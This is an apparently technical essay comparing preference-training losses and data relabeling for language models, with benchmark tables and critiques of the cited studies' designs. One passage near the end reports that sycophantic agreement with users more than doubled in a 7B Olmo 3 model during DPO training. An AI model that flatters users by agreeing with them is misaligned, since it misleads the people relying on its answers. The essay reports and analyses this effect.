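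*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines why implicit rewards can be less reliable than the scores of a trained reward model. A trained reward model calculates its score from a vector that represents the whole prompt and response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends more directly on the exact tokens. In one experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the trained reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

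The implicit rewards did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time, so they had learned the opposite preference for the reworded texts. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of another with the same meaning but different tokens. The reverse is also possible, so lowering the reward of a good rejected response may make some rewordings of it more likely. A low implicit reward is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped giving a whole kind of answer.

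They also trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models. Implicit rewards were consistently less accurate on the UltraFeedback test set. They also did worse when the responses were in new wording or in French or Spanish, but as well or better on math and code. This doesn't quite match the earlier results, where implicit rewards kept up on familiar data and fell behind on unfamiliar data. Their accuracy seems to depend on how the data are unfamiliar, and they are particularly weak on new wording.

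In the newest comparison, Zhou and Li also found that a reward model judged responses more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. Both models were built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model scored the response in the requested style higher in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward and 50% for guessing. It picked the best of four responses 39.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the implicit reward.

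These studies test whether a score correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt, but not whether an 8 on one prompt means the same as an 8 on another, which relabeling also requires. Still, they suggest that a simple alternative to the two-round procedure is to train a separate reward model on the same pairs and relabel with its scores. This needs no more data than the two-round procedure and also takes one extra training run, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two.

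## Can the scores go into the loss instead of the prompt?

Relabeling leaves the DPO loss alone and changes the data. The main alternative keeps the pairs as they are and changes the loss, so that the lead a pair asks for depends on its score gap. NVIDIA did this in 2024 with reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), its answer to the unlearning it suspected in its own DPO runs. Let $h$ again be the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, and let $s$ be the score gap. The loss on one pair is

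$$\ell_{\mathrm{RPO}}(h) = \sigma(\eta s)\log\frac{\sigma(\eta s)}{\sigma(h)} + \big(1-\sigma(\eta s)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(\eta s)}{1-\sigma(h)}$$

The number $\eta$ converts points of score into units of implicit reward, and NVIDIA set it to 1. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(h)-\sigma(\eta s)$, which is zero when $h=\eta s$. With $\eta=1$, the target lead is 1 for a pair scored 9 and 8, and 8 for a pair scored 9 and 1. If other pairs push the lead on the near-tied pair past 1, RPO pushes it back toward 1.

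DPO would reach the same leads if it had many votes on each pair, because the RPO loss is the many-votes loss with $\sigma(\eta s)$ in place of the vote share, minus a constant. A score can therefore replace thousands of votes, provided that a point of score really corresponds to a unit of reward.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's follow-up, shows that several older losses are special cases of RPO. DPO is RPO with an infinite score gap on every pair. Conservative DPO, which adds label smoothing, gives every pair the same finite gap. IPO also uses one gap for all pairs, but replaces the KL divergence with a squared distance.

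### Losses with a target and losses with a margin

Fisch and colleagues had proposed a simpler loss, *Distilled DPO*, in 2024. They train a separate reward model on the preference pairs, score both responses with it, and minimize $(s-h)^2$, which is again lowest at $h=s$. They prove that if the data covered every possible response, the model with the lowest loss would be the ideal solution to the original reinforcement learning problem. Real data cover only a tiny fraction of these responses, so the theorem describes the loss's target but guarantees little about models trained in practice.

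Viano and colleagues add three losses that use both the label and the score gap:

- RDPO (ratings DPO) minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(h-\tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}s\big)$. A smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the scores.
- RIPO (ratings IPO) minimizes $\big(h-\tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}s-\tfrac12\big)^2$.
- ML-RDPO (maximum-likelihood RDPO) minimizes $-\log\sigma(h)+\tfrac{(s-h)^2}{2V}$, the DPO loss plus a weighted Distilled DPO loss. $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the score gap.

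The table shows what each loss pushes the model toward. It uses $\eta=1$ for RPO and the settings Viano and colleagues chose for their larger models, $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$ and $V=0.01$, and it assumes that scores enter the loss in points. The last column compares how strongly each loss pushes on the two pairs at the start of training.

| Loss | Best lead, 9 against 8 | Best lead, 9 against 1 | First push on the wide pair, relative to the near-tied one |
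|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | No limit | 1.0 times |
| RPO | 1 | 8 | 2.2 times |
| Distilled DPO | 1 | 8 | 8.0 times |
| RDPO | No limit | No limit | 1.4 times |
| RIPO | 1.5 | 8.5 | 5.7 times |
| ML-RDPO | 1.003 | 8.000 | 8.0 times |

Unlike the other methods, RDPO never stops pushing the two responses apart. It only moves the point at which the pressure starts to ease, from a lead of 0 to a lead of $s$. Viano and colleagues observe that margin losses of this type don't penalize exceeding the margin. On the near-tied pair, RDPO pushes harder than plain DPO at every lead. When the response scored 9 is ahead by 2, the DPO weight has fallen to 0.12, while the RDPO weight is still 0.27. RDPO therefore protects a good rejected response only in relative terms, because pairs with wide score gaps keep large weights for longer and developers stop training on all pairs at once.

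The RDPO loss comes from adding the judge's score to the reward that DPO infers from the labels. With many votes per pair, the best lead in RDPO is the log-odds of the votes plus the margin. For the pair scored 9 and 8, with 73% of votes for the better response, the best lead is 2, which would be the correct answer to the original problem if the KL penalty were halved. With a single label, though, the log-odds term is infinite, just as in DPO.

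A finite best lead is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because its effect on the odds depends on $\beta$. In the example with only two possible responses, starting from even odds, the response scored 8 keeps a 27% share at $\beta=1$ and almost nothing at $\beta=0.1$. NVIDIA searched for the best $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1. RPO may therefore preserve good runners-up or only stop suppressing them a little sooner, depending on the $\beta$ a developer chooses.

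These losses don't rule out likelihood displacement either, because each depends only on the lead, as the DPO loss does. NVIDIA kept a small extra loss term on the chosen responses even in its RPO runs.

Fisch and colleagues do have a remedy that acts on individual responses. What they call the pessimistic version of their loss adds a penalty proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is the average fall in log-probability of the reference model's own responses. The penalty therefore discourages unlearning bad responses as well as good ones. They tested it on summaries, using training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. Distillation, and the pessimistic versions especially, did about as well as DPO and IPO when the data were unbiased and significantly better when the data were biased by length. This is evidence of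 robustness to misleading labels, but they did not measure what happened to good rejected responses.

### The gap is all that these losses see

A pair scored 9 and 8 has the same score gap as a pair scored 3 and 2, so all five of the new losses treat them identically. In Distilled DPO, the target lead is 1 for both. The losses therefore only partly answer the complaint that DPO reinforces poor winners. A narrow win by a poor response counts for less than a wide win by a good one, but exactly as much as a narrow win by a good one. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave methods that use the individual ratings for future work.

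Relabeling uses the absolute scores. Zhang and colleagues put the 3 or the 9 into the prompt, so the model can tell the two narrow wins apart. This requires an 8 to mean about the same on every prompt. The losses in the table don't require that, because an error that shifts all of a prompt's scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. This makes them a natural fit for reward models trained on pairs.

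Methods that put the scores in the loss need them to be scaled correctly, while relabeling mostly doesn't. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they rescaled their scores to 1–5 or 1–100. In RPO, moving from a 10-point to a 100-point scale without adjusting $\eta$ would raise the target for the near-tied pair from 1 to 11.

### NVIDIA's three rounds

NVIDIA first trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO and then ran three rounds of RPO, each starting from the result of the previous one and using it as the new reference model. The scores after each stage were:

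| Benchmark | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval (instructions, strict, by prompt) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (math) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

The gain in IFEval is very large, and nearly all of it came in the first round. HumanEval then fell in the second round and MT-Bench in the third, so the results are more mixed than NVIDIA's summary that the model "keeps improving" suggests.

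I would be tempting to credit the new loss, but too much else changed along with it.

NVIDIA expanded the dataset from 160,000 pairs to 300,000 and filtered the chosen responses less strictly. It also reduced the weight of the extra loss term on those responses and updated the reference model to a later checkpoint each time. No run continued with DPO on the larger dataset, so we don't know how much of the gain DPO would have achieved.

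RPO may have made the looser filter possible. DPO trains on a pair scored 3 and 2 as strongly as on any other pair, which is why NVIDIA screened out poor chosen responses. RPO aims for only a small lead for the chosen response in such a pair, so a developer can keep it. If so, the loss and the data improved the results together, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

### The same losses on the same data

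Sun and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real users, and scored them with Nemotron-4's reward model. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random other response as the rejected one. They then treated the same reward model as the truth and measured how often it scored the trained model's responses higher than the starting model's.

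| Loss | 8B, similar prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, similar prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| RPO | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO with squared distance | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

SimPO is a DPO variant that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length. The loss in the last row, for two responses, is the same as Distilled DPO's. The results for the smaller model are averages of three runs, with margins of error of 2 points or less. Each result for the larger model comes from one run.

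RPO did no better than DPO, even in a setting that was close to ideal for it. The score gaps were exact, because the judge that supplied them also did the final grading. If ignoring the gap seriously hurt average quality, RPO should have scored higher. The result doesn't prove that DPO didn't suppress good rejected responses, because the average reward can rise even as the model loses some of its good answers. But it does make the loss function an unlikely explanation for NVIDIA's 16-point jump on IFEval.

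The squared version did clearly worse, although it has the same best leads as RPO. One possible reason is that the widest score gaps dominate its training, since the first push on a pair scored 9 and 1 is eight times as strong as on a pair scored 9 and 8. In RPO, the push on a wide pair fades long before the lead reaches its target. When the target is 8, the slope is already below 0.01 at a lead of 5.

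Other choices mattered more than the loss. When the 70B model sampled fresh responses during training, RPO with four responses per prompt had a win rate of 85.7% on similar prompts, against 77.1% with a fixed dataset. But that advantage depended on having the true judge. A loss that matches scores more closely also matches their errors more closely, and with a reward model trained only on the preference pairs, the win rate was 52.9%, barely better than no training. For the 8B model, the learned rewards kept rising while the true ones fell.

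### What accurate ratings can add

Viano and colleagues make the best theoretical case for putting ratings into the loss. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 8, only about one vote in 3,000 goes to the worse response under the Bradley-Terry model. It would therefore take many thousands of votes to distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of 9, whereas an accurate rating gives the gap directly.

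Their theorems turn this into rates. Let $N$ be the number of pairs and $R$ the largest possible reward. The known bound on DPO's shortfall from the best model contains an error term proportional to

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \propto \frac{R^2 e^{4R}}{N}$$

Let $\mathrm{Err}(\hat r)$ be the mean squared difference between the rated and the true reward gaps. With the right $\beta_1$, the shortfall of RDPO is at most proportional to

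$$\sqrt{\min\{\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{DPO}},\,\mathrm{Err}(\hat r)\}}$$

RDPO learns faster when the ratings are accurate, because the second term then determines the bound. With poor ratings, the bound reverts to DPO's. For ML-RDPO, $R^2+V$ replaces the exponential in $R$ when the noise is small.

These bounds are a limited guide to practice for two reasons. First, they are upper bounds, so they describe only the worst case for each method. With rewards up to 10, the factor $e^{4R}$ is about $10^{17}$, which is far too large for the bounds to be informative about a dataset of 60,000 pairs. Second, the theorem for RDPO covers only models whose lead stays within a fixed distance of the margin, which excludes by assumption the endless widening that the plain loss allows. Viano and colleagues tried adding a penalty to enforce that restriction, which slightly helped Llama and Mistral models and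 slightly hurt Zephyr.

For their main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on a version of UltraFeedback with GPT-4's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the models' responses against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO won on Arena-Hard with all three models. On AlpacaEval it came second or third, while ML-RDPO won with Mistral and Zephyr and RPO won with Llama. DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only the preference labels, did worse, as did Distilled DPO, which uses only the ratings.

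The exact figures they print are for Zephyr on AlpacaEval, where they chose their settings. The model won 15.1% before preference training, and the standard errors are about 1 to 1.5 points for most rows:

| RDPO, $\beta_1$ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, $V$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
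| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

Both methods can improve the model by 8 points or make it worse. RDPO with $\beta_1=1$ adds a margin of only 0.1 to the near-tied pair, so it is nearly plain DPO, and it left the model worse than before training. The shared settings, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, may therefore not have suited DPO. Viano and colleagues picked the best of five values for each of their own methods using one of the benchmarks they report. This favors those methods for Zephyr, though they reused the same values for the other two models.

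Their comparisons with older losses need similar care. At $V=1/100$, the rating term of ML-RDPO outweighs the DPO term by 200 to 1 on the first step for the near-tied pair, so the loss is almost Distilled DPO. Yet they trained Distilled DPO at a tenth of the learning rate because they found it needed the lower rate. They also write RPO's KL divergence in the opposite direction from NVIDIA's. The target is the same, but the pressure fades whenever the lead is far from zero, even if the lead is also far from the target. This could be why they found RPO hard to tune.

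The tests with corrupted ratings are more convincing because they compare a method with itself. Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in up to 30% of the pairs while keeping the labels. Performance fell quickly when the ratings had a strong influence ($\beta_1=1/40$), but hardly changed with $\beta_1=1/10$. The loss function may explain this stability. Swapping a 9 and a 1 changes the margin from 8 to −8 and reduces the pair's weight to 0.0003, so RDPO almost ignores the pair. Distilled DPO would train the model to favor the worse response by 8. ML-RDPO has the practical advantage that it can use pairs without ratings. On Mistral-7B, it still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

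The benefit seems larger for small models. After RDPO training, three SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters beat their starting versions in more than 90% of comparisons. The best $\beta_1$ for the largest of these was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for the 7-billion-parameter models. The theory doesn't explain this difference.

### Scores without a winner and a loser

Once every response has a score, there is little reason to reduce them to pairs at all. Sun and colleagues extend RPO to $K$ responses by turning their scores into target shares:

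$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\eta r_j}}$$

The model's implicit rewards are converted to shares in the same way, and training moves these shares toward the targets. Take four responses scored 9, 8, 8 and 1. With $\eta=1$, their targets are 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.0002. At the start all four implicit rewards are zero, so each response has a share of 0.25. The first step pushes the best response up by 0.33, the worst down by 0.25, and the two responses scored 8 down by only 0.04 each. DPO would push either of those two down by 0.5 if it were paired with the response scored 9.

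In theory, this is what a good rejected response needs, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments, going from two responses to four brought no significant improvement. The 8B model's win rate on similar prompts rose from 69.1% to 70.2%, and the 70B model's fell from 78.7% to 77.1%.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) had already introduced two losses for scored responses. InfoNCA uses target shares of the same form and includes DPO as a special case. NCA goes further and gives each response a target of its own:

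$$\ell_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[q_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward of response $i$, and the loss is lowest at $\hat r_i=\log(Kq_i)$. For responses scored 9 and 8, the targets are 0.38 and −0.62. They differ by 1, as in RPO, but now the response scored 9 has to become more likely than it was before training, so likelihood displacement raises the loss. For the four responses above, the two runners-up each have a target of −0.17, which keeps their likelihoods almost unchanged.

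The paper reports that methods trained on scores beat those trained on preferences because they make full use of the weaker responses. It also finds that the pairwise version of NCA beats DPO on complex reasoning, which it attributes to keeping the probability of the data from falling. But the pairwise version doesn't use scores, and sets the target share to 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. This addresses displacement by giving the chosen response a finite target, but it doesn't address unlearning, because the rejected response still falls without limit.

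Viano and colleagues question whether training should always keep a chosen response's probability from falling, since a chosen response with a low rating may not be worth protecting. NCA treats low-rated and high-rated chosen responses alike, because its targets depend only on differences between scores. Responses scored 2 and 1 get the same targets as responses scored 9 and 8.

### Choosing easier pairs

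Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving out near-tied pairs, without changing the loss or the prompt. In the vitamin D example from UltraFeedback, the four responses scored 3, 4, 5 and 5 for instruction-following. If the scores in a pair must differ by at least 2, only the two pairs that match a 5 with the 3 remain, and GPT-4's response, which scored 4, is no longer in any pair.

Dropping near-tied pairs loses little reliable information, because judges most often get those pairs wrong. But it also removes the only examples that distinguish good work from slightly better work, and a model that is already good may need those most. A minimum gap also doesn't protect every good response. A response scored 8 that lost to one scored 10 passes the filter, so a developer who cares about unlearning would have to cap the rejected response's score as well. NVIDIA's filter for its DPO run required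 a good chosen response but set neither a minimum gap nor a cap, so it removes a pair scored 3 and 2 and keeps a pair scored 9 and 8.

A more radical version creates the gap deliberately by taking the rejected responses from a much weaker model. Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality within a pair is what matters, and that the chosen response needn't be good in absolute terms. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been fine-tuned but not preference-trained, on pairs from small models. When the chosen responses came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the trained model scored on average 0.4 points higher than the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers had used strong models to produce far better chosen responses. In another run, training on chosen responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points,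 even though that model is worse at GSM8K than Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

This weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' objections to DPO. They worry that it reinforces poor responses that beat worse ones, but training on such pairs improved the model here. The model seems to learn how the better response differs from the worse one, and it can use this to produce responses better than either.

The idea has since been used in a full-scale open model. The Allen Institute for AI's report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes responses that were no longer useful for further training on their own. Its developers recovered a training signal by pairing them with rejected responses that were deliberately as bad as possible, then training with DPO. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for Olmo 3 include 125,000 pairs with chosen responses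 from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. Another 125,000 pairs come from a GPT judge that takes the quality difference into account. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks follows DPO, as in Tülu 3.

Pairs like these contain few excellent rejected responses, and the model in training would seldom have written them anyway. But this protection only holds on average. Qwen3-0.6B probably answers many easy questions perfectly well, and always rejecting its response without using a judge makes those good answers less likely too.

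The rule also teaches every other difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. The 2026 study found that the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. A judge that reads both responses can mark down the one that flatters the user, but a rule based on model size rewards whatever the larger model does more often.

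## Does relabeling produce better models, and is it because good rejected responses are kept?

In most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, DPO on relabeled data produced a better model than plain DPO. But their ablations suggest that keeping good rejected responses accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

The main experiment used UltraFeedback with GPT-4's scores and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four were ordinary chat models. The fifth, SPPO, is a version of Gemma-2-9B-It that had already gone through a different preference method, self-play preference optimization, on UltraFeedback. The models then took three tests, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, describe as follows:

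- AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's response to each one with GPT-4 Turbo's own.
- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult technical prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins.

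Researchers still use all three, for instance in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Each table cell gives the scores before training, after plain DPO, and after DPO on relabeled data. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19.65 / 18.76 / 25.99 | 7.67 / 7.66 / 7.69 | 17.0 / 17.6 / 18.3 |
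| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.93 / 21.46 / 31.17 | 7.90 / 8.33 / 8.47 | 24.3 / 21.9 / 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.79 / 28.67 / 31.20 | 8.44 / 8.47 / 8.47 | 26.9 / 33.0 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.20 / 50.70 / 59.27 | 8.54 / 8.54 / 8.59 | 42.8 / 35.8 / 43.9 |
| SPPO | 55.60 / 52.75 / 60.97 | 8.40 / 8.41 / 8.73 | 47.6 / 40.4 / 49.0 |

On AlpacaEval, relabeling beat plain DPO for every model, by 7.3 points on average. On MT-Bench, the two methods scored nearly the same, with a tie for Llama and differences of 0.05 or less for Mistral and Gemma.

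On Arena-Hard, the lead is about 8 points for Qwen2, Gemma and SPPO, but 0.7 for Mistral and 1.4 for Llama. Zhang and colleagues report no margins of error, but *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives Arena-Hard confidence intervals of about 1.6 to 3 points either way for a Qwen model of similar size. The leads for Mistral and Llama could therefore be due to chance.

Much of the large lead on Arena-Hard comes from avoiding the damage done by plain DPO. Gemma scored 8.1 points higher with relabeled data than with plain pairs, but plain DPO had lowered its score by 7.0 points, so the gain over the model before training was only 1.1 points. The same is true of SPPO.

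Plain DPO was a weak baseline. It raised the five AlpacaEval scores by an average of only 0.4 points and lowered the Arena-Hard scores by an average of 2.0. Zhang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ and the batch size for plain DPO and reused those values for relabeled data, which if anything favors plain DPO. But they used one combination for all models and mention only one learning rate, while Meng and colleagues found tuning crucial for every method of this kind.

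The data may have mattered more than the settings, because UltraFeedback's responses come from other models. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, ranked by PairRM, plain DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 18.84 points. Relabeling then added 6.44 points, about a third as much. A developer who can sample new responses from the model being trained should probably do that before trying relabeling.

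### Another round on the same data

SPPO had already been trained on UltraFeedback, so training it again on the same data tests whether a model can still learn from data it has seen. Its AlpacaEval score started at 55.60. Further training with plain DPO lowered the score to 52.75, while DPO on the relabeled data raised it to 60.97. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that relabeling gets more out of a dataset.

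It does look that way, but reusing the data probably isn't why plain DPO did harm. Gemma-2-9B-It, the model SPPO was built from, hadn't been through SPPO's extra training, and plain DPO lowered its Arena-Hard score by almost as much (7.0 points, against 7.2 for SPPO). A better clue is the length of the responses. This table shows how plain DPO changed each model on Arena-Hard:

| Model | Change in score | Change in average response length |
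|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +6.1 | +29% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | +0.6 | +2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | −2.4 | −10% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | −7.0 | −16% |
| SPPO | −7.2 | −21% |

The more plain DPO shortened a model's responses, the more its score fell. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, or some other change may have caused both. But it suggests that plain DPO on UltraFeedback trained some models to write shorter answers, and that the judge scored them lower for it.

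Relabeling would limit this kind of damage whether or not the rejected responses were good. The reversed pairs cancel any push that doesn't depend on the goal score, including a push toward shorter answers. After relabeled training, the link between length and score disappears. Mistral's Arena-Hard responses became 79% longer than the starting model's, but its score rose by only 1.3 points, while Llama's responses stayed about the same length and its score rose by 7.5 points.

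### Where Qwen2's ten points came from

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their ablations on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored 9.71 points higher on AlpacaEval when trained on relabeled data than on plain pairs. The last column below shows the share of that gain each version achieved. It is calculated from their scores and does not appear in their paper.

| Training data | Goal of 10 in the prompt at test time? | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Share of the gain |
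|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pairs | No | 21.46 | 0% |
| Plain pairs | Yes | 24.44 | 31% |
| Relabeled, without high-scoring rejected responses as goals | Yes | 29.36 | 81% |
| Relabeled, half of the prompts | Yes | 29.56 | 83% |
| Relabeled, all | Yes | 31.17 | 100% |
| Relabeled, without low-scoring rejected responses as goals | Yes | 31.81 | 107% |

The shares don't add up to 100%, because each row changes something different and the effects can overlap.

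Asking the plain DPO model for a score of 10 raised its win rate by 2.98 points. That model had never seen such a prompt in its DPO training, so this part of the gain didn't come from relabeling. Zhang and colleagues point out that the prompt can't explain the rest. A stricter control would also put "10" in every prompt during plain DPO training, so that the model was trained with that text before being tested with it.

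Relabeling also doubles the number of pairs. To rule that out as the cause of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues relabeled only the first half of UltraFeedback, which gives as many pairs as the original dataset but from half as many prompts. Qwen2 kept 83% of its gain from full relabeling, but Gemma kept only 28%. Gemma scored 50.70 with plain DPO, 53.12 with half the prompts relabeled, and 59.27 with all of them relabeled. Zhang and colleagues describe the result of relabeling half as comparable to relabeling everything, which isn't true for Gemma. More training or more varied prompts therefore seem to matter a good deal for Gemma.

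Training on half the data may also have been less of a disadvantage than it seems. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), models trained with DPO on a carefully selected part of a dataset matched or outperformed models trained on all of it. The first half of UltraFeedback was not carefully selected, but plain DPO on that half would still have been a useful comparison. So would plain DPO on the full data with twice as many steps, to match full relabeling.

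### What happens without the good rejected responses

The filtering experiment comes closest to testing the explanation that motivated relabeling. Zhang and colleagues removed the reversed pairs whose goal was the high score of a rejected response, so a good rejected response appeared only as the loser, as in plain DPO. The win rate fell by 1.81 points, and the model kept 81% of the gain from relabeling. If relabeling worked mainly by protecting good rejected responses, most of that gain should have disappeared. Removing the reversed pairs with low goals raised the score by 0.64.

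If we take these results at face value, using good rejected responses as goals explains less than a fifth of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the high-scoring responses helped more than the low-scoring ones, as their theory predicts. But the two filtered models differ by only 2.45 points, and by only 0.24 without the length correction.

"A fifth" is a rough estimate. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 30%, a rough calculation gives a standard error of 1.6 points for each model and up to 2.3 for the difference between two models. The true loss from removing the good responses could be anywhere from zero to 6 points, and variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also don't say which scores counted as high or how many pairs each filter removed.

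Either kind of reversed pair might also make up for the absence of the other, since any reversed pair teaches the model to pay attention to the goal score. If so, removing both kinds would lower the win rate far below the 30.0 or so expected if their effects added up. A run on UltraFeedback with no reversed pairs would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report none for Qwen2.

The earlier runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses did include that version, which beat plain DPO by 6.41 points with ArmoRM's scores. Nothing in that run protected rejected responses, so keeping good ones can't explain the gain. With PairRM's scores, the reversed pairs accounted for 54% of the total gain. Good rejected responses contributed roughly that much at most, because the reversed pairs also included poor responses and made training longer.

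The results better fit another of Zhang and colleagues' criticisms, that plain DPO doesn't distinguish good chosen responses from poor ones. Putting a score in the prompt fixes this even without reversed pairs. The 2.98-point gain with plain DPO suggests that some of the benefit may also come from asking for excellent work in the prompt.

Relabeling may still preserve good responses. In the likelihood test on UltraFeedback, the probability of good rejected responses fell less after relabeling. It might also have fallen only a little in the filtered model, because similar responses won under similar goals in other pairs, but nobody measured this. The evidence that this probability affects benchmark scores is weak, because the scores rose even when the good rejected responses could only appear as the losing response in a pair.

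### Longer answers and GPT-4's preferences

Relabeling made some models much more verbose. On AlpacaEval, SPPO's responses were 65% longer after training on relabeled data than after plain DPO, Mistral's were 38% longer, and Gemma's were 28% longer. Language-model judges often favor long answers, so SPPO's uncorrected win rate rose from 40.58 to 66.41, while its length-controlled win rate rose by only 8.2 points.

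Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain how the correction works. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{std}(\Delta\text{length})}\Big) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline and $x$ is the instruction. The first difference measures the models' general quality, the middle term measures the effect of length, and the last term accounts for differences in instruction difficulty. Setting the length term to zero and calculating the win rate from the rest of the formula estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

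The correction reduces the advantage of long answers but doesn't always remove it. When Dubois and colleagues told models to answer in as much detail as possible, the corrected win rate rose from 25.3 to 30.3 for Claude 2.1 and from 30.2 to 33.8 for a 2023 version of GPT-4, but fell slightly for Mixtral, from 23.7 to 23.2. Some of the extra detail may have been useful. But since asking for detail can add up to 5 points, part of the 7 to 9 points that Mistral, Gemma and SPPO gained may also come from longer answers.

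Longer responses can't explain Qwen2's gain, because its responses were almost exactly as long after relabeled training (1,789) as after plain DPO (1,797). They also can't explain Llama's smaller gain of 2.5 points, because its responses became slightly shorter.

The choice of judge is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gain. GPT-4 scored the training data and another version of GPT-4 judged the results, so a model that learned GPT-4's preferences more precisely would do better even if people noticed no difference. Plain DPO also learns from GPT-4, but only which response it preferred. Relabeling also helped when the scores came from PairRM or ArmoRM, so the whole gain is unlikely to come from matching GPT-4's scores. Dubois and colleagues found that length-controlled win rates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous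 models. That correlation is across 38 models of very different quality, though, so it is weaker evidence about two versions of the same model.

Label smoothing is less of a concern because when Zhang and colleagues used it, they applied it to both kinds of training data, and Mistral gained 7.2 points without it.

All five models are small and date from 2024, so it's unclear how much relabeling would improve a much stronger model. The old Arena-Hard scores are also becoming harder to compare with new ones. *LSC-DPO* (2026) leaves the benchmark out of its main results because earlier papers used a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It also regrades several older models with GPT-4.1.

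### Comparisons with other methods

Zhang and colleagues also compare relabeled DPO with methods that change the loss. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on its own responses, with PairRM as the judge, they list these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| KTO | 33.1 |
| IPO | 35.6 |
| RPO | 40.8 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 |
| Plain DPO | 41.8 |
| SimPO | 44.7 |
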